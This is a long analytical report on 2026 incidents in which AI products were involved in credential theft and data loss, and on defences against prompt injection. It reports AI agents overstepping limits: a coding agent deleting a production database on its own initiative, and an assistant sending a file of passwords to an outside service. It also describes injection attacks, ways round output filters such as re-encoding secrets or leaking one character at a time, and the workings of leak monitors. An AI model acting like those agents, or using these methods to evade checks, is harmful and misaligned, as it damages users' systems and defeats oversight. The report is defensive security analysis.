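Variables without the flag were readable, and the attacker read them. Vercel's bulletin describes them as variables that "decrypt to plaintext", which means they were encrypted in storage (Vercel, 2026). Trend Micro's account is inconsistent on this point. A table lists them as unencrypted, citing Rauch, but the text reports Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypts every variable in storage. Encryption in storage protects against someone who steals the disk, but it did not stop this attacker, who was inside a system that could decrypt the values.

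The flag seems to have worked. Arcade, which sells a way to connect agents to other services, writes that there is no evidence that anyone accessed the sensitive variables. But the flag was off by default, so a developer who pasted in a database password without turning it on got the weaker protection. Vercel has since improved its handling of variables and lists "stronger defaults" among the changes.

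Vercel first told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials, and later found a few more affected accounts. It has never published how many customers were affected. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this incident. GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket helped Vercel check the software packages it publishes, and none had been altered. Vercel maintains Next.js, which a great many websites use, so a malicious version would have done far more damage than the malicious version of Cline. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, six months after announcing it.

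One Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had notified him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that one of his keys had leaked. He said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one person's account, but if he is right, someone had published or used a stolen variable before Vercel's other customers had reason to replace theirs.

An attacker using the name ShinyHunters claimed the breach and, according to The Hacker News (2026), offered the data for sale at $2 million. Trend Micro describes the same sum as an alleged ransom demand made over Telegram, and notes that known members of ShinyHunters denied involvement. No one has publicly verified what the seller had. The asking price is poor evidence of a loss, because a seller can set any price.

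### LiteLLM: a gateway to many models

Companies that use models from several suppliers often send their requests through a gateway, which forwards each one to OpenAI, Anthropic or another supplier with the right key attached. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. The machine running it tends to hold keys for many suppliers, so a thief who gets malicious code into LiteLLM can steal those keys without breaking into any of the suppliers.

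On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used for remote logins, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* also lists cryptocurrency wallets. People who used LiteLLM's official container image (a package of the program and everything it depends on) were not affected, because the image was set to use a specific older version.

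*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, says that somebody closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem from the owner's account and that hundreds of bots filled it with junk comments. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the maintainer's accounts.

The attackers had probably come in through a security tool. LiteLLM's automated build always fetched and ran the newest version of Trivy, a scanner that looks for known flaws, and attackers had tampered with Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that all the build steps shared one environment where the publishing passwords were permanently stored, so the scanner could read them. At Cline, a minor job could reach the release job through a shared cache, but at LiteLLM the two kinds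 of job weren't separated at all.

In August, Hudson Rock analysed a stolen archive of 153 gigabytes and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. The releases were available for 40 minutes, and Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that they "may have exposed" credentials. A domain can appear in such an archive because one employee's address was in a file, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers broke into 2,488 companies.

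#### The October release

LiteLLM published a malicious version again on 21 October 2026, and the company was more to blame this time. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a file that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

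On 10 October an attacker used it. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The one they had been given belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions. GitHub normally asks owners to prove their identity again before a sensitive change, but according to Jensen and Wang it doesn't do this for that type of token. The attacker now had the owner's rights over every repository.

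He used them to steal the tokens of two more engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account that works only on one device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang admit that he could have removed the rule himself with the owner's token, and think he used several identities to attract less attention.

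The measures LiteLLM had adopted after March did not stop him. It had begun to sign its container images so that users could check where they came from. But in October, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, the company's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. A signature shows that a release came from the official system, but not who controlled that system at the time. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, though that change alone wouldn't have prevented this release.

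The version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads, which, as with Cline, is not a count of victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives the usual number of downloads as 23 million a week, which works out at roughly 240,000 in the same time. Perhaps four out of five users were spared because they had pinned an older version, or because their tools waited before fetching new ones.

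The malware targeted users of AI tools. It looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the suppliers' keys from the gateway's database. About four and a half hours after the release, someone was testing which models they could run with stolen Amazon credentials, presumably to use the models at the owners' expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October. Australian police have charged two men in connection with the group that investigators link to the March attack, but the October attacker has not been identified.

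Reports from the first two days give a different origin. Help Net Security repeated LiteLLM's early belief that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an exposed internal server, probably through a recently patched flaw. LiteLLM withdrew that explanation on 23 October.

### Are these ordinary supply-chain breaches?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, and such attacks long predate chatbots. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the Vercel breach "in effect a double supply chain attack", because it went from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. Trend Micro describes the techniques as well established. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft maintained that a compromised GitHub account, not a weakness in Drift, caused its breach.

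The attackers got in through an unrevoked key, a tampered scanner and, reportedly, an infostealer, any of which could have been used against a company with no LLM products. The group behind the March attack on LiteLLM had also tampered with KICS, another security scanner, which has nothing to do with language models. Using legitimate tokens to move from one system to the next already had a name, "authorization sprawl", which Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack coined for attacks on ordinary office systems.

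Salesloft's defence is narrower than it sounds, though. Drift's software may have had no flaw, but Drift's cloud environment held the tokens, and customers had given them to Drift. The objection also doesn't explain why the thefts were worth so much. That depended on what the credentials allowed, which was often far more than the task required:

| Product | Task | What the stolen credential allowed |
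|---|---|---|
| Drift | Record website visitors as sales leads | Export accounts, staff lists and support cases |
| Context.ai's office suite | Build documents and act in the user's applications | "Allow All" permissions in a company's Google Workspace |
| LiteLLM's Agent Platform | Propose changes to code | Owner's rights over every repository |

Drift is a weaker example of an effect of AI than Context.ai's suite. Sales software connected to Salesforce long before it included AI chatbots, and a simple contact form might have needed much the same token. Ordinary software does a fixed set of things, so its makers can list the permissions it needs. An agent meant to do whatever the user asks may need the mailbox today and the calendar tomorrow, and a maker who wants it to work on the first attempt will be tempted to ask for both in advance. Such broad permissions aren't necessary, because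 Context.ai's product could have asked for calendar access when a task first required it, although this would have interrupted the user.

LiteLLM's agents, by contrast, did not need broad access. Their task was to propose changes to code, and GitHub can issue a token that permits little more than that. Somebody had connected an experimental tool using whatever login was at hand. People did the same with scripts before there were agents, but those scripts were usually kept on the token owner's computer. This platform was a shared service that anyone with the master key could access over the internet.

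The gateway is the clearest change. Companies switch between models, and keeping the keys in one place makes this easier, whereas a company that uses one database has little reason to run a program that holds passwords for ten. A gateway also helps security, since a company can set limits and cancel keys there without searching through all its programs. But one bad release of the gateway can expose all the keys.

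AI products have also changed who decides to connect a system. No one at Vercel seems to have reviewed Context.ai as a supplier, because an employee could connect it himself in a few clicks. Employees have long connected other online tools this way, but the decision is more serious when an assistant needs access to the user's mail and files to work. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other companies could check whether their staff had approved it. It estimated that the compromise might affect hundreds of users in many organisations. Some had probably tried the assistant once and forgotten about it, and Context.ai had already shut the product down by then.

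## Model or integration: where each chain could have been broken

Researchers reached Copilot's data and the GitHub agents' keys by getting a model to follow instructions in a stranger's text, while the thieves in the Drift and Context.ai cases apparently never dealt with a model. The remaining cases fall in between. Where the fault lay matters because it affects who can correct it. The model's maker can train it to resist manipulation, and the company that connects it can change its permissions and the checks around it.

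### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker's input | Authority held by the system | Missing check | Loss | Victims | Exploited or demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Text of an email | An employee's access to company mail, files and chats | A rule keeping outside mail apart from internal files | Internal data in Copilot's context | None known | Demonstrated |
| GitHub agents | Titles, issues and comments | Keys and tokens held by the job | Limits on the agent's tools and on the secrets it could reach | API keys and GitHub tokens | None known | Demonstrated |
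| Cline | Probably an issue title, later a stolen npm token | Publishing rights, reachable through a shared cache | Separation of the jobs, and a test that the old token was dead | An unauthorised release | People behind about 4,000 downloads | Exploited |
| Instagram | A plain request for a password reset | Power to reset any account's password | Comparison of two email addresses | Control of accounts | 20,225, by Meta's count | Exploited |
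| Grok and Bankrbot | A public post addressed to Grok | Transfers from the wallet tied to Grok's account | Whose request the order was | Tokens worth about $174,000, mostly returned | The wallet's unclear owner, and DRB holders | Exploited |
| METR | A request typed into an open dashboard | A server holding an API key | A working login, and a spending limit | About $600,000 in free credits | METR and its supplier | Exploited |
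| Drift | Stolen OAuth tokens | Customers' Salesforce records and some mailboxes | Narrower permissions, and a limit on where requests could come from | Sales records and the passwords in them | At least 22 companies | Exploited |
| Context.ai | A stolen OAuth token | A Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | Review of the "Allow All" permissions | Vercel customers' readable variables | An unpublished number of Vercel customers | Exploited |

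In every row, the system could do something that the attacker could not do himself.

### Replaying each case with one change

One way to separate the model's share of a failure from the integration's is to imagine each case with only one of them fixed. In one version, the model never obeys injected text and the permissions stay as they were. In the other, the model is the same, but the company has set the right permissions and added the missing checks. The improved model still receives only the input that the real one received, so it can't take account of a fact the software left out, such as that the person typing doesn't own the account.

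| Case | Would a model that never obeyed injected text have prevented the loss? | Would correct permissions and checks have prevented it with the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes, but Copilot would have been less useful |
| GitHub agents | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | Undecided, probably yes | Yes |
| Instagram | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Undecided, probably not | Yes |
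| METR | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | In part |
| Context.ai | No | Probably |

EchoLeak and the attacks on the GitHub agents worked only because the model followed the attacker's instructions. If the model had treated the email or the title only as information, it would have returned an ordinary answer or review. Better integration would also have stopped these attacks. Microsoft could have excluded outside email when the model answered questions about internal files, and the makers of the GitHub agents could have given them fewer tools and kept the keys in a vault.

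Nobody has published evidence of how the npm token left the Cline project. A model that ignored the issue title would have blocked the most likely route. Cancelling the right token in time would have broken the chain however the token got out.

At Instagram, comparing the two addresses would have stopped the reset link. Resistance to injected text would not have helped, because the request looked like an honest owner's. Some doubt remains about the model only because Meta hasn't published the model's instructions.

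Grok probably only translated a message. The model behind Bankrbot might have refused the order if its input had also included the attacker's post, but it is unclear whether the post was included. Bankr's old rule of ignoring Grok would have stopped the transfer either way.

At METR, the open dashboard made the stranger appear to the agent to be the researcher. The stranger could have taken the key from the server even if the agent had refused.

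Copying records with Drift's tokens did not require a model, and narrower permissions would have reduced the loss without preventing it. At Vercel, a setting that blocked "Allow All" would probably have kept the thief out of the employee's account.

A model that fully resisted prompt injection would clearly have prevented only EchoLeak and the attacks on the GitHub agents, and both were demonstrations without known victims. Thieves may also be using prompt injection, but their victims may never notice it, whereas researchers look for injection flaws and publish them.

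The comparison is also biased towards integration, because hindsight nearly always reveals a check that would have prevented the loss, while only one kind of improvement to the model is considered. A fairer test is whether a competent team would have had the check beforehand. Comparing the addresses, testing the login page and confirming that an old token no longer works are all ordinary practice. EchoLeak is harder to judge, because Microsoft already had several checks in place and the most reliable restriction would remove something customers want.

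### The argument for fixing the integration

The strongest reason to start with permissions is that they determine how large a loss can be. At METR, the same mistake by the agent would have done far more harm if the server had held a key for unreleased models. Drift's customers lost data through an LLM product even though the model was not at fault.

An attacker also can't talk ordinary code into anything. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a system prompt and tried nine configurations, from no defence to all defences combined. The attacker was a program that wrote ten attacks per round, scored the replies and rewrote the most successful attacks for the next round. It ran for up to 500 rounds. Both the attacker and the target used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

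After 25 rounds, most defences looked fairly good. In longer runs, every defence that relied on the model or on screening the input ended in a near-complete leak:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's text above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |

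The only single defence that held was a filter in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, a total of 30,000, so the count is unclear.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both looked for exact matches with the secret text. A reply that gave a secret in another encoding would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and Guan used the same trick against GitHub's secret scanner. Deep and colleagues' company, Swept AI, also sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends.

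Another result qualifies their claim that a model can't protect itself. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1 and a single secret scored 0.3, so no attack leaked a complete secret. The weak defences did much better together than any of them did alone, at least over 500 rounds.

The test covered secrets that a user tries to extract by typing. An output filter would not have protected Grok's wallet, because the post that triggered the transfer contained no secret.

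### The argument for fixing the model

An assistant is useful largely because it reads text from strangers and can act on it. The bicycle shop's assistant can't answer tickets it isn't allowed to read. If tight limits make the assistant useless, companies will loosen them, and the model's own resistance to attack then matters a great deal.

In an example from *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), a user asks an agent to book a table on a website using login details from a local file, and the web page contains an injected instruction. A defence that trusts only the user's request blocks the agent from entering the email address and password, because neither was in the request. A defence that rejects the whole page also removes the content the agent needs to make the booking. Both defences stop the attack, but they also prevent the booking.

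Zhang and Lu report that CaMeL, a defence that derives its rules mainly from the user's request, completed none of the 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark, where outside text often contains instructions that the agent needs. They propose a rival defence and tested partly on old models such as GPT-4o, so their result warrants some caution. But *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also concludes that most defences can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way.

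Zhang and Lu's own defence is a small model that splits up each piece of outside text and passes on only the parts the task needs. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o as the agent, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8 to 4.4 per cent, and the agent completed more tasks than without it. But the filter could still let through false information that is relevant to the task, such as a false account number in an otherwise genuine invoice the agent has to pay.

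The risk also grows with how much the user leaves to the agent, and people want agents mainly for requests that leave a lot open. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of repeating a fixed list, sorted simulated banking tasks by how fully the user had specified them. Without any defence, its attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases where the user left the action open, and in 13.9 per cent where the request was complete.

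### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

Several papers from 2026 report how many harmless tasks an agent still completes with a defence in place. Their models and tasks differ, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Defence | Source | Harmless tasks completed without it | Harmless tasks completed with it | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control | *SPA* | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
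| Injection filter | *AutoDojo* | 89.5% | 54.4% | 0.0% |
| Injection classifier | *Least-Privilege Auditing* | 67.1% | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Limiting the agent's tools | *Least-Privilege Auditing* | 67.1% | 69.7% | 6.5% |

Information-flow control labels data by its origin and blocks actions that would send it somewhere it shouldn't go. In *SPA* (2026), it reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. It added very little protection, because only 0.4 per cent of attacks had succeeded without it. That rate was probably low because the agent in that system makes its plan first.

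The filter tested in *AutoDojo* was also a poor trade-off. The model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, already resisted more than 90 per cent of the fixed attacks without it. The filter stopped the rest, with a loss of 35.1 points, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

Limiting the agent's tools worked much better. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a model chose the relevant tools from the task description before the agent started, so an injection that arrived later could use only those. The agent completed about as many of the 76 tasks as before. This is the best evidence here that least privilege need not make an agent much less useful, though the attacks were fixed and not adapted to the defence.

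Limiting which tools an agent can use doesn't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice also contains an injection asking for a different standing order to go to a stranger's account. Both requests use the same function with different details, so a defence that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or block both.

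*Ajar* therefore offers each defence tool calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow. Each unnecessary call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment to a third party. The score is the weight of the allowed calls divided by the weight of all the unnecessary ones. If a test consists of nine harmless reads and one such payment, the total weight is 36. A defence that allows the reads and blocks the payment scores 25 per cent. A defence that blocks the reads and allows the payment scores 75 per cent, although it blocks nine of the ten calls.

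Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on 97 harmless tasks. Two of them left almost the same amount of unnecessary power available, but task completion was 37 points higher with the slightly stricter one. So the loss in completed tasks depends heavily on how a company builds the restriction.

A restriction that stops most attacks can also block many legitimate actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) put a permission gate outside the model, where each approval covers one exact action. The attack success rate fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, but the gate refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions. If each ticket at the bicycle shop needed one action, one customer in nine would be delayed.

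### How far a model can resist

Training makes some difference. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gave two models the same 20 tasks and planted an instruction in the result of a tool call. When the instruction was in the first result, GPT-4o-mini followed it in 12 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Haiku's score is partly due to caution, because it called fewer tools and the planted text sometimes never reached it. The study is small, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model.

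Newer or more capable models aren't always safer. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), more than 90 per cent of 500 attacks succeeded against each of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when the agents decided each step as they went. The paper attributes this to the models' skill at following complex instructions. Making a plan first reduced the attack success rate for most models, but made the agents less able to deal with the unexpected.

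Ye and colleagues offer a deeper explanation for such failures than missing training examples. To study how a model internally represents the source of a text, they put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of the role tags. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

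They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's own reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83 per cent when the researchers removed all the tags, and 85 per cent when they marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The ratings depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. In four models, the probe still gave text that sounded like a user a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's when it was inside the tag for tool results.

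This confusion predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secret file away. The researchers presented the same command in 212 different ways. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of coming from the user, and 70 per cent where it gave the highest. In a separate chat test, attacks with fabricated reasoning in the style of the model succeeded 61 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent when the researchers kept the argument and changed the style.

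If Ye and colleagues are right, a model that resists known attacks may have learned to recognise their wording but not who is speaking, and would then fail when an attacker finds new wording. Recognising the wording may still work well in practice, since Anthropic's coding agent resisted all 720 attempts in the test the company commissioned. Ye and colleagues could probe only four open models of moderate size, and it isn't known whether the largest models have the same weakness.

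### Catching a leak in progress

A company that can't fully trust the model or restrict it enough could watch for secrets being leaked. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, June 2026) combines three monitors to do this.

One monitor reads the model's internal activity before the model writes anything and looks for signs that the model is about to use a credential. On Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the monitor separated attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with false alarms on 1.5 per cent of the harmless prompts. Changing the encoding didn't help the attacker much, because the monitor doesn't depend on the wording of the reply.

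Another relies on honeytokens, which are fake credentials planted beside the real ones. If an attacker can't tell them apart and takes one at random, the chance of catching him is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *k* is the number of fakes, *m* the number of real credentials and *β* the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With one real key, four fakes and a 1 per cent miss rate, it is about 79 per cent. The chance collapses if anything in the text shows which key is genuine.

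The remaining monitor adds up leaks across a conversation, since an attacker can ask for one character at a time so that no single reply looks suspicious. It estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and steps in when the total nears a limit. The estimate can't exceed about 4.1 bits per reply, so with a limit of 10 bits the monitor normally needs at least three replies before stepping in.

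Chauhan and Revankar tested the monitor on 50 conversations they had invented, each 20 turns long. It detected 90 per cent of the slow leaks, while detectors that judged each reply separately detected between 0 and 12 per cent. The monitor missed leaks in which the attacker finished early. Starting a new conversation would also reset its total.

The study's largest gap is that its monitors don't inspect tool calls. Agents often use credentials in these calls, and the GitHub Copilot agent leaked its tokens in a file it added to the project. Reading a model's internal activity also requires access that companies renting the model through an API don't have.

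### Damage without an attacker

Some agents have caused similar damage without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The incident entry quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it met an obstacle, it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also seemed to remove the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours.

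Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment. Abdelwahab admits that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). It now applies the 48-hour delay to the API too.

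Immunity to prompt injection would not have helped, because nobody had injected anything. Either a token limited to the staging environment or a model that stopped and asked would have prevented the deletion. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly choose tools with more power than they need, and do so more often after a temporary failure. The PocketOS incident similarly began with an obstacle. In the study, prompt instructions helped only a little after such failures, while training the models to prefer the less powerful tool helped substantially.

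PocketOS is one incident, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. The accounts also come from a founder and a supplier who each had reason to blame somebody else. Railway's delay is a good remedy for deletion, but it wouldn't help with theft, because nobody can undo the copying of a customer database.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case described by the security company NordLayer, in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file containing the access token it needed, along with production passwords and logins for other systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Once, when a copy of the project lacked the file, it collected all the computer's environment variables instead.

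In a second case, the company's approved connection blocked an employee's assistant from some internal documents. He asked whether a new API token would get round this, and it did. The employee chose to bypass the restriction, so the case is a weak example of an agent ignoring rules.

NordLayer sells monitoring for this kind of problem and doesn't name the companies. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the passwords, so the ten sessions are evidence of exposure, not theft. Storing the one token in a separate file would have kept the other passwords out of those sessions without any change to the model.

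## How common these incidents are

The seven cases are atypical because their public records are unusually good. Outsiders could reconstruct the Instagram takeovers because hackers posted videos of them, and METR itself described the theft it had suffered, five months later.

Nobody keeps a complete list of incidents to check the cases against. There are only partial counts, and they measure different things:

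| Kind of count | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Events that somebody made public | Thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed |
| Survey | What managers say happened at their company | Whatever the managers don't know about |
| Scan of the web | Hostile text on public pages | Emails and private files, and whether any agent obeyed |
| Bait experiment | Uses of a planted secret | Thieves who copy the secret and never try it |

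### Lists of public incidents

PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* is a list kept by a company that sells security for AI systems. It has 33 entries dated from 1 July to 21 October 2026, and its short summaries allow a rough sorting:

| What the entry describes | Entries |
|---|---|
| A flaw or a researcher's demonstration, with no theft mentioned | 20 |
| AI agents that caused damage or broke rules without an outside attacker | 8 |
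| An attack by outsiders | 5 |

At least 12 of the 20 flaws and demonstrations involved feeding hostile text to an AI system but, judging by the summaries, none of the five real attacks did. The five attacks were the October release of LiteLLM, the theft of keys from OpenCode Console, two reports of infostealers that copy coding agents' tokens, and attacks on an ordinary software flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents. The tracker does include an earlier example of criminals using prompt injection, a June campaign called Hades that put injections in malicious software packages to mislead the AI systems that check packages for malware.

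Researchers often publish demonstrations because they can earn a bounty or a conference talk. Six of the 20 entries date from 5 to 11 August, around the time of the large security conferences. Companies usually have reasons not to disclose a theft, and many do so only under pressure from a notification law, a journalist or angry customers.

The tracker also misses real losses. It includes the GitHub agents, Vercel and Instagram incidents, but has no entry for the transfer from Grok's wallet in May, or for METR's disclosure and the break-in at Zeabur in August. We can't tell from it how common thefts are, because it leaves out three thefts of this size and includes laboratory attacks.

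The number of entries also doesn't measure how many separate failures or victims there were. Two entries, from 27 March and 1 April, seem to describe the same malicious release of LiteLLM. In another, a Meta model reportedly reached real systems during a test because of the same testing supplier's mistake that led to other incidents on the list. The takeover of up to 20,225 Instagram accounts is a single entry.

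The severity scores don't separate actual harm from possible harm. Two flaws in Cursor, with no mention of theft, score 8.2 out of 10, while the October LiteLLM release, which probably stole credentials, scores 7.8.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys can include incidents that never became public. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches found that 13 per cent of organisations had reported breaches related to AI, and that 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*. The 13 per cent is not a rate for companies in general, because all 600 organisations in IBM's sample had suffered a data breach of some kind. It represents about 78 organisations, about 76 of which lacked the controls.

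The 97 per cent figure comes closest to a breakdown by cause, but it does not show that poor integration is to blame, because an organisation can lack a control and lose data for some other reason. To interpret the figure, we would need to know what share of organisations without an AI breach also lacked the controls. If that share were 95 per cent, the missing controls would explain almost nothing. IBM also sells security products and services, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need better controls.

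Other surveys give very different numbers. SC Media's *Why AI software bills of materials are essential to AI trust* (2026), an opinion column, cites a "2026 State of AI Report" in which 88.4 per cent of organisations had at least one security incident involving agents in the past year. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* cites a survey in which one in five heads of security reported a major incident caused by AI-written code.

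These surveys asked about different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A breach usually means that someone accessed data without permission, whereas an "incident" could be as minor as an employee connecting an unapproved tool. The column quotes the 88.4 per cent without defining an incident, so the figure can't be used to estimate thefts. The column argues that companies should keep an inventory of the components in their AI systems, and a high number helps that argument.

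ITPro's article is mainly about a study with a clearer method, in which the security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI firms. Wiz reported that 65 per cent had leaked verified secrets. Since 65 per cent of 50 is not a whole number, Wiz presumably counted only the companies it found on GitHub. One company with no public repositories and 14 listed members had still leaked something, while another with 60 public repositories had not. Wiz tried to warn all the companies, but half the warnings went unanswered or didn't arrive.

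Wiz sells protection against this sort of leak, but its claim is easier to check than a survey answer because it concerns whether secrets are on GitHub. It shows only that the secrets were exposed, and a thief may never have found them.

### Hostile text on web pages

In 2026 Google searched the public web for indirect prompt injection. It used snapshots from Common Crawl, a free archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The search covered static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections. Google first looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek.

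Google found many false matches. Much of the suspicious text was in research papers, educational blog posts and articles about prompt injection, so simply counting matching phrases would have overstated the number of attacks.

The real prompt injections Google found on the web included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, and helpful guidance for agents. Some were malicious. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that a "small number" tried to get an AI to send data out. One asked for the contents of a folder that holds keys for remote logins. Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the exfiltration methods researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

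Help Net Security was more alarmed by the same findings and wrote that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. It also drew on a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. Google's interpretation fits its own evidence better, but Google has an interest in a reassuring conclusion because it makes AI products that read the web.

Google's scan could not count successful attacks, because a stored page shows that somebody planted a text but not whether an agent read or followed it. The number of hostile pages also isn't enough to calculate the risk to an agent. If a scan found 1,000 hostile pages among 2 billion, an agent's chance of reading one would not necessarily be one in two million, because agents don't choose pages at random and attackers will try to put their text where agents look.

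The scan also did not cover the places where most of the attacks in the seven cases began. The EchoLeak demonstration used an email, which a search for known patterns might have missed anyway because Aim Labs had written it to look like an ordinary message to a colleague. The instruction to Bankrbot came through posts on X, and Google left social media for a separate study. The hostile issue on Cline's page kept its title for only about five minutes, so a monthly snapshot would almost certainly have missed it.

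Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents with indirect prompt injection. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers. Some attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command on its machine. They couldn't see the agent's reply, so they had to check another way whether the command had run. These attempts show that attackers use prompt injection outside the laboratory, but the targets were decoys, which attract attackers who scan the internet for any open system.

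### Bait keys in two million prompts

From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos and creator of the hacking tool Metasploit, tested what happens to prompts after customers send them. Many customers use a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many companies that run the models, known as inference providers. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts, each containing as bait a unique web address and a set of fake credentials, including keys to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account.

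UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore put each secret key in only one request to one provider. Nobody could plausibly guess a key, so anyone who tried one must have obtained that prompt or a copy of it. To narrow down which company in the chain had leaked a key, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and noted which routes led to misuse. Providers had refused some of the stolen requests before a model ran, which he took as evidence that thieves were copying the data where it entered the provider's systems.

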